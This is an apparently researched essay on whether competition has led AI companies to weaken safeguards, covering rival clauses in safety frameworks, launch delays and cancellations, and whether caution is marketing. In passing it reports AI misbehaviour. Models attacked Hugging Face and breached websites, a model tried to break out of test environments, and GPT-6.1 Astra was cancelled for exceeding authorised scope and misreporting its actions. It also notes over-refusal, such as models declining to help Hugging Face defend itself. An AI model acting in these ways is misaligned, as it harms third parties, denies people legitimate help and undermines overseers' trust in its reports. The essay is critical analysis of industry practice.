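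Wright says the likely customers are software developers tired of refusals, especially Anthropic's, but gives no sales figures. Wright calls it reckless to solve over-refusal by removing safeguards altogether. In the filter example, this would be like raising the threshold to 100, which would let through every harmless request and all 1,000 harmful ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was alarmed that US companies could sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Abliteration's argument about security testing is a good reason to serve vetted professionals, but it doesn't justify giving the same help to everyone who dislikes being refused.

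### Telling a reasoned change from a concession

A change can be both profitable and right, so profit alone doesn't show that a company's reasons are false. Those reasons are more credible if the company published them before it had a product to defend. OpenAI set out its principle of intellectual freedom six weeks before it relaxed its image rules. That counts in its favour, but the principle was broad enough to support almost any relaxation, and Jang's specific reasons appeared only in launch week.

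Tests are better evidence, particularly if the company measures both error rates under the old and new rules using the same definition of harm. Otherwise it can report fewer failures by narrowing what counts as harm. Any new safeguard should also work before the company removes the old one. OpenAI announced a date for erotica too early by this standard, but it kept the old restrictions while the age check was inadequate.

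A company that loosens a rule just after a rival does may be copying the rival, but companies also often change their rules at a launch because that is when new filters are ready.

A company's reversal of a change is harder to interpret. Jang wrote that revising a policy after feedback isn't a failure, which is reasonable if critics tell the company something it didn't know. OpenAI could easily have predicted the objections to its looser copyright rule for Sora 2, yet it backed down within three days. It had better reasons to shelve erotica, since by then it knew that the age check made errors and that OpenAI's advisers had fears about the feature. But it could have tested the age check and consulted the advisers before Altman announced the feature.

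## Have companies rewritten their safety rules because of their rivals?

OpenAI decided its rules on pictures and erotica one feature at a time. For the most dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, the large AI companies write their rules in advance and publish them as safety frameworks. Several have included clauses on what they may do if a competitor is less careful.

Such a clause is good evidence of how a company thinks competition might affect its safeguards, because its leaders approve the text, usually before a particular launch depends on it. But the company may never use the permission, and a company without such a clause can still weaken its safeguards.

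### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company sets out how capable a model has to be before it needs stronger safeguards, what those safeguards should achieve, and who decides whether they are good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. It deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

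Each area has two thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

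The decision on a model goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper testing.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.
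4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review it, and the board can reverse it.

The chief executive or the same deputy also appoints the group's members and may decide without waiting for their advice. So unless the board steps in, someone with strong commercial reasons to launch makes the final decision.

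Much depends on what "sufficiently" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, argues that OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If a company never states how reliable a filter must be, outsiders can't easily tell when it has accepted a less reliable one.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

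In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI included a passage on "marginal risk", meaning the danger that its own model adds to what other models already pose. If another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. In this context, adjusting them means lowering them. OpenAI set four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the other company has done this.
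- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to support that claim.

In its shorter announcement of the revision, OpenAI mentioned only a rival that "releases" such a system. The full text also covers a rival that has developed one but not released it, which outsiders would find much harder to check.

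Fortune (2025) reported that the clause immediately drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The revision also loosened OpenAI's rules by removing persuasion from the abilities the company had to test for under the framework. OpenAI said it did this because the risks of persuasion don't fit its definition of severe harm, and it didn't mention competitors.

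The condition about overall risk is stricter than it looks, because a company that relaxes its filter can increase the risk even if it stays stricter than its rival. Suppose 1,000 dangerous requests reach a company whose filter blocks 99% of them, and everyone it refuses tries again at a rival that blocks 80%. The company answers 10 requests and the rival answers 198 of the other 990, for a total of 208. If the company relaxes its filter to 81%, it answers 190 and the rival answers 162 of the other 810, for a total of 352, an increase of more than two-thirds. Relaxing the filter would leave the total unchanged only if the rival blocked nothing.

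The promise to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. Suppose companies A and B each require a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and each may go lower only if the other does so first. Then A wrongly concludes that B's filter blocks only 95%, and lowers its own to 96%. B correctly measures A's filter at 96% and lowers its own to 97%, so one mistake has left both companies below their original standard.

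If both companies measure accurately from then on, OpenAI's condition reverses the slide. A's filter is weaker than B's, so A has to raise it above 97%. B then has to go higher than A, and they soon return to 99%. But both may stay at the lower level if each believes its own filter is the better one. This can happen because a company tests filters against the attacks it knows about, and its engineers have already prepared their own filter for those. The condition also gives little protection if a third company has no such rule, because A and B may then go down to just above that company's level.

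Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. OpenAI did not attach the four conditions to this judgment. The group could therefore accept a somewhat weaker safeguard because similar models were already available, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered a requirement.

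OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties in California and the European Union, commits the company not to release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's other document, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. A rival's carelessness might therefore justify a lower standard under the other document while this one still prohibited the release, although OpenAI makes the first judgement of what is acceptable.

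### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In the original 2023 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July 8, describes the old commitment as one that applied whatever other developers did. That is slightly too strong, because Anthropic had allowed for exceptions from the start:

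| Version | What Anthropic allowed itself because of other developers |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. |
| October 2024 | Lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. |
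| February 2026 onwards | Go ahead without meeting the standard it recommends for the whole industry, except in certain situations where it must delay. |

Anthropic's 2024 exception was close to the one OpenAI adopted six months later. If a rival was careless, Anthropic could make an exception to its promise to hold back. Under the 2026 version, Anthropic promises to hold back only if its rivals' behaviour, or its lead over them, makes this worthwhile.

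Some of Anthropic's safeguards do not depend on what its rivals do. Its policy lists what the company plans to do by itself next to what it thinks every developer should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will keep filters at least as robust as its first ones, whatever its competitors do. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that developers show that even teams backed by powerful states couldn't use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe, but says it cannot guarantee this level of safety alone.

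Its commitments about competitors apply only to models that can automate AI research, except the last:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.
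- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires a delay in the case that most worries critics of AI companies, where several companies are similarly advanced and one is careless. The second commitment applies only if *all* the relevant competitors are careful, so one reckless company releases Anthropic from it. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations too, and it did delay training its next model in late 2026. But a promise to consider a pause leaves the choice to Anthropic, which the old policy was supposed to prevent.

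If Anthropic thinks the industry's risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other companies' models, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how much this affected its decision. It must also describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's, which leaves the decision to the chief executive unless the board intervenes. But unlike OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't promise to remain more protective than the careless competitor.

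### Was competition the reason?

Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason for rewriting its safety rules. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Companies rarely state this motive openly, so critics usually have to infer it from dates or unnamed staff.

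Anthropic also had reasons besides competition for rewriting its policy. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the change, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments and prefers ambitious goals, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic adds that fixed lists of controls for future models proved too rigid. These arguments might have led to a rewrite even without competitors. But competition, unlike these arguments, explains why Anthropic made its promises to delay depend on what its competitors do.

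Anthropic therefore clearly weakened a written standard because of its rivals, but the rewrite is not evidence that the company released a model with weaker safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet, though the most important changes concern what Anthropic will do with future, more capable models.

Anthropic has loosened other parts of the policy without mentioning rivals. In October 2024 it raised the maximum time between full assessments of its models from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left staff too little time to improve their tests. On May 14, 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its next level of security had to stop. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. Anthropic argued that dangerous users were more likely to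 obtain an unguarded model by jailbreaking it than by stealing it. The timing is consistent with pressure to launch, but it is weak evidence on its own, and Anthropic's argument is reasonable.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind took a similar position a year before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. It added that it might decide whether to adopt the framework's measures based on whether other developers did something similar. It set no conditions like OpenAI's, which left it freer than OpenAI to adopt fewer of its planned measures.

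Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, has no clause about competitors but could have a similar effect. Meta defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If another company's model already made the attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model no longer uniquely enabled it. Each careless release by a competitor might make it easier for Meta to release a model of the same ability. OpenAI's biology thresholds avoid this problem because they compare a model with the tools available in 2021, so rivals' later releases don't affect the comparison.

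### Should a careful company stop alone?

Anthropic argues in its defence that the danger to the public comes from all companies together. If one company paused while the rest carried on, it says, the least careful ones would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its most advanced models, which it needs for some safety research, and perhaps its influence on governments and other developers. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

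The strength of this defence depends partly on how much one company's restraint achieves. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. The company gets little in return, but everyone else still gains substantially. The defence also assumes that the company will use its position to make AI safer. If it mainly uses that position to build stronger models sooner, its competitors have to hurry as well, and staying in the race adds to the danger.

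The objection is that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. A company that is far ahead can stop for a few months and lose little. A company whose rivals are close and careless would lose a lot by stopping, and that is exactly when Anthropic no longer promises to do so. A rule like this may also weaken the pressure on competitors to be careful, since each would expect its own caution to make Anthropic hold back only if every other leading company were careful too.

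Anthropic's conditions give rivals some reason to improve. If every rival can show that it has strong safeguards, Anthropic must match them or delay. But such promises work only if companies can see what the others are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. When the evidence is unclear, the policy doesn't require it to delay.

Another difficulty is that each company judges its own case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all describe themselves as responsible developers, so each can reason that the world would be worse off if it fell behind, though at most one of them can be the most careful. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring the board and the Trust to approve such reasoning, but review by outsiders with no stake in the company would be better. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report on models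 that can automate AI research only if the company has removed important information from the public version or the Trust requests the review.

The new wording is more honest, which counts in its favour. If a company knows it would break a promise under pressure, it does better to withdraw the promise in advance than to abandon it in the week of a launch. But people had relied on the old promise, and may have joined Anthropic or trusted it more than its competitors because of it. They also have less reason to trust the new promises, since Anthropic can rewrite them with the approval of its own board.

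### Signs that a company has used such a clause

OpenAI would have to announce that it was using its clause, and it made no such announcement when it described changes to its safety practices in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the changes mainly to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI also made its safeguards stricter, for example by adding monitoring that it estimated needed about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

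Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its whole framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, mentioned other developers as a reason to prepare for similar abilities appearing elsewhere, not as a reason to require less of OpenAI.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and still referred readers to the 2025 framework. By then, OpenAI had introduced stronger safeguards for Astra but had not updated the framework.

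Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen". It had therefore given up its commitment because of what it expected its rivals to do. If Anthropic later relies on rivals' weak safeguards to justify a risky model, its policy requires it to explain this in a published report. At OpenAI, a similar judgement could stay within the Safety Advisory Group's ordinary assessment of baseline risk.

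## When have companies delayed or cancelled a launch, and is caution also publicity?

Safety frameworks leave companies a lot of freedom, so a company's actions shortly before a launch are better evidence of its priorities than its written rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have both held models back on safety grounds, sometimes with rivals close behind. Sceptics reply that this is good publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is.

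### GPT-2 and the first Claude

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in February 2019 because the model could continue a piece of writing convincingly, and the company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released smaller versions first and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Waiting cost OpenAI little money because it wasn't selling GPT-2.

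Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the middle of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It used the model for safety research and didn't release it to the public until March 2023, later explaining that it hadn't wanted to speed up the AI race. This may have been the most expensive launch delay by any AI company, since ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot. The delay also brought Anthropic almost no publicity at the time, because few people outside the company knew about the model.

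### The Mythos restriction

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because it feared that hackers would misuse the model. OpenAI took a calmer line shortly afterwards, when it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for people who defend computer systems. It said its safeguards were good enough for a broad release of its current models, according to Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security*. It wanted tighter controls only for models it had trained to be more permissive about cybersecurity work.

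At the end of the month OpenAI restricted access to its next such model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Sam Altman had criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos, and Clauday's *Sam Altman Eats His Words on Cyber Access* calls the restriction a "climbdown". That is a little unfair, because OpenAI had already said that specially permissive models needed tighter limits. But within weeks of the criticism, OpenAI's managers were acting on a worry about hackers similar to Anthropic's, even though they had strong commercial reasons to dismiss Anthropic's.

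Such limits can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the start-up tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused to help. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that Hugging Face used an open-source Chinese model instead.

### The pause on GPT-6 Astra

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some training for GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the attack. On August 7 it announced a further pause, after tests over the previous few days had shown that Astra might be at the Critical threshold for hacking. A model at that threshold can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

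Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI was the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. But according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company stopped only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements.

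OpenAI released Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after it announced the pause. A spokesperson told reporters the release had been delayed by "a certain number of weeks", but OpenAI had never published the original date, so outsiders can't check how long the delay was.

The company did use the time to add safeguards:

| Safeguard | What OpenAI changed for Astra |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | In tests of jailbreaks for hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. |
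| Risky accounts | Astra refuses a wider range of hacking requests from users OpenAI considers high-risk. |
| Monitoring | Separate programs check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task. |
| Access limits | At launch, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. |
| Internal security | OpenAI encrypts copies of the model, isolates its test environments and runs behaviour tests before staff can use a new version. |

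These measures inconvenience customers. OpenAI warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The public version of Astra won't even write a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and business customers can't use the model until an administrator turns it on, according to The Next Web (2026). A company that cared only about its launch would be unlikely to choose these settings.

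OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack. It gave each model extremely hard hacking exercises and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that a lack of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Even after the delay, Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

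### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the model due to follow it in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the news and OpenAI confirmed it the same day, according to Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

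In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Kobie (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". A model that asks permission at every obstacle isn't much use as an independent worker, but one that always finds a way round may use an account without being told to. The persistence OpenAI wanted to sell may therefore have partly caused the failure.

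OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after the cancellation, on November 17. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new top model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

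OpenAI planned to use the cancelled model's base for further research, according to Davis's summary of the Journal's report, *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (2026). If GPT-6.2 Astra came from that base, the cancellation was in practice a delay for more training. That would still be a good outcome if the training corrected the faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on deception, one of the two problems that led to the earlier model's cancellation.

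This is the clearest case of test results stopping a launch. OpenAI had set a release month and nearly finished the product, and its competitors were moving ahead, but it abandoned the plan because of two findings.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several steps in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026):

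- Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until January, at least six weeks later than planned, so that it could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.
- It moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

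Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's six-week training delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei also said Anthropic might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

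The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, was less impressed by the training delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the group's modelling suggests the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is much smaller than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues, so staff can keep finding improvements to use when training starts.

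Anthropic has only promised to try the 14-day wait, but it could matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

The training delay could be useful, and could cost Anthropic money, even if it has only a small effect on dangerous capabilities. Six weeks of work could make the model's weights much harder to steal. Anthropic could also lose six weeks of sales from the new model even if the industry's overall progress hardly changed. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that the delay gives society much extra time, but it is poor evidence about Amodei's sincerity.

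### Who says the warnings are marketing?

Critics have accused AI companies of using fear to their advantage since 2019, when Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping GPT-2 and spreading fear. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that suited it. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's treatment of its Mythos model fear-based marketing, shortly before OpenAI restricted its own cybersecurity model.

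Some journalists have been sceptical too. An article republished by TechYes (2026) describes a trend of companies "branding their top models too dangerous for public release". After Astra's launch, TechRadar ran a headline noting that OpenAI had released the model despite having warned about its hacking skills (Fadilpašić, 2026).

The critics have a plausible explanation of how such warnings could make money. Customers can't easily measure a model's ability, so they may take a company's fear of it as a sign that it is unusually good. Restricted access makes the model seem more exclusive. The warning may also persuade investors that the company is ahead, and governments that they need its advice.

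Warnings about AI hacking benefit companies more directly, because the companies that give them also sell protection against AI attacks. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue and made them a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. A business that believes Astra can break into well-protected systems has a good reason to use Astra to check its own systems.

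OpenAI mixed warnings with promotion. Two days after the company announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as trying to regain the initiative.

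### The replies

A company can profit from a warning that is also true, just as a locksmith can profit from warning about real burglars. To show that a company's caution is only marketing, a critic would need evidence that the company exaggerated the danger, or that it would have released the model if the delay had impressed nobody.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype and "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to have the rules written in its favour. He says Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit". In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha rejects the idea that Amodei writes such essays to protect his market position, and sees him as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming. Neither reply is much help to a reader who doesn't already trust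 Amodei.

Amodei gives a better answer in his November essay, where he openly says he wants people to notice Anthropic's caution, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. On this account, publicity spreads one company's restraint to others, and an unnoticed safeguard would do less good.

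The strategy depends on Anthropic remaining an attractive competitor, which gives the company a reason to keep building stronger models. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the recruiting effect is real but points out that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI. He considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the trade-off is worthwhile.

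Warning that a model is a brilliant hacker also advertises its ability, but warning that a model misreports what it has done is bad news for a company that wants businesses to trust its models with their work. The marketing theory therefore fits Mythos and GPT-6 Astra much better than GPT-6.1 Astra. It also doesn't fit the first Claude, which Anthropic held back without telling potential customers.

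### What did the delays cost?

If caution were only publicity, companies would probably choose cheap delays. The costs varied a good deal:

| Decision | Length | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | About nine months for the full model | Little revenue, since OpenAI wasn't selling it |
| First Claude (2022) | Most of a year | A chance to launch before ChatGPT |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | No general release | Sales to the public |
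| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | Some weeks | Research time, computing power and some early sales |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Two and a half to seven weeks until a successor | Some sales of an improved model |
| Anthropic's next model (November 2026) | At least six weeks | Part of its lead, and staff time on more capable models |

Astra's delay came at a bad time for OpenAI. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that the company's releases had already fallen behind its rivals' pace. In August OpenAI said that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold eleven days after the pause began. Those delays are more convincing evidence of real caution than the announcement is, because pausing research doesn't attract customers.

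Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI's business less than it appeared to. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two smaller models the week before, so its customers already had something new. It also still sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model from the same generation as the cancelled one. We can't infer from this decision whether OpenAI would cancel a launch if its best model were a year old and losing customers.

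Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports the jump. The company had gone public only 11 days earlier, and newly listed shares can move sharply for many reasons. But investors evidently didn't expect the measures to seriously harm the business. They may have thought that greater care made an expensive accident less likely, or that a company able to wait six weeks must be well ahead of its competitors.

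The rise supports the claim that caution can pay, but it doesn't show that Amodei chose the delay for that reason, since he couldn't have been sure how investors would react. Anthropic's existing products stayed on sale, so the measures had little immediate effect on its income. The pause on general releases could become much more expensive if the filters take a long time to improve and rivals launch better models in the meantime.

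Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### Did outsiders confirm the danger?

Outside tests can reveal whether a company exaggerated. The widespread misuse OpenAI feared from GPT-2 didn't appear during the staged release, and two graduate students published their own copy of the full model before OpenAI released the original. OpenAI was probably too worried about the model, but its concern may still have been sincere, since it had said from the start that it was uncertain.

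The evidence for Mythos is better. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The simulation had no human defenders, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. The results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, but not the most alarming predictions of what hackers would do with it.

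OpenAI's evidence about Astra came largely from its own tests and the experts it worked with. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In another test it discovered two more unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers. The maintainers can check whether the flaws are real, so inventing them would be much riskier than inventing a score on a private test.

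The system card also includes evaluations by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. These evaluations cover Astra's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, but not its hacking ability.

The public evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra comes from OpenAI, but outside confirmation matters less in this case because the results were embarrassing. A company has little reason to exaggerate its model's dishonesty, though it might exaggerate the model's skill to impress customers.

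Anthropic's November measures are harder to check because the model they concern doesn't exist yet. ABC News reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at certain well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate supports Amodei's general worry about speed, but it can't show that the next model would have been unsafe if Anthropic had trained it in November.

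### Would they have stopped without public scrutiny?

OpenAI made both of its 2026 decisions under unusual pressure. It slowed Astra weeks after the Hugging Face attack. By the time it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, 53 images from ChatGPT users had leaked, and OpenAI had admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites. It issued an update about the Australian intrusions on the day of the cancellation, according to One News Page's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The New York Times published its story about the ignored security warnings the next day.

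Releasing a model that went beyond its instructions would have been especially risky for OpenAI's reputation that autumn. But the test results were essential to the decision, since OpenAI was still planning the October launch when most of these incidents were already public. Scrutiny may have made managers take the results more seriously, but it can't explain why they stopped this model after releasing GPT-6 Astra and two smaller related models the same month.

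Anthropic was under less obvious pressure in November. Nolan reports mounting criticism from AI safety specialists, once the company's closest allies, and METR had just published findings about the speed of Anthropic's work. But no regulator had set Anthropic a deadline and, according to Amodei, there was no incident to respond to.

GPT-2 and the first Claude show that a company can hold back a model without a scandal. But neither company faced much competition for customers then, because ChatGPT had not yet shown how large the market was. In 2026, companies faced both fierce competition and intense scrutiny. The evidence lacks an example of a company holding back a valuable model when it had close rivals and no outside scrutiny.

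Companies may have quietly cancelled launches, but such decisions usually leave no public record. OpenAI confirmed the end of GPT-6.1 Astra only after a newspaper had reported it. Evaluators who work inside the companies, as some now do at Anthropic, could eventually provide evidence if they are free to describe cancelled launches.

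## Do comparisons across companies and over time show weaker safeguards?

Journalists investigate launches that go wrong, such as the GPT-4o update or Grok's image-editing feature, and rarely write about launches that go well. Individual cases therefore can't show whether competition usually weakens safeguards, even if the evidence in each case is good.

Suppose companies launch 100 models, half of them after hurried tests, and 10% of each half end in scandal. Hurrying doesn't change the scandal rate, but reporters would still find five scandals that followed hurried tests, and staff who blamed the hurry. Nobody would write about the 45 hurried launches that caused no trouble. The bias can also run the other way, because a company that skips a test without a scandal is unlikely to say so, and scandals may therefore understate how often companies cut corners.

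Collections of complaints also can't show how common misbehaviour is, because they don't count the times an agent did its job properly. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving and describes them as "Reports, not verified events". About 79% of the reports describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% describe severe harm.

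Safeguard weaknesses that are fixed before a model's release, like one in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, rarely make the news. The biosecurity group SecureBio got access to the model on October 26, 2026, three weeks before its release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the separate misuse filters switched off, an early version rarely refused one kind of dangerous biology request. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. Versions with all their safeguards on had refused these requests throughout.

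### Four things that can change separately

A claim that safeguards are getting weaker could mean several things:

| What may change | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Strength of the safeguards | How often attacks on them succeed |
| Strength relative to the model's abilities | How much harm a successful attack could do |
| Length of testing | How many days, and how many testers, the company allowed |
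| Openness | How much the company publishes about its tests and their results |

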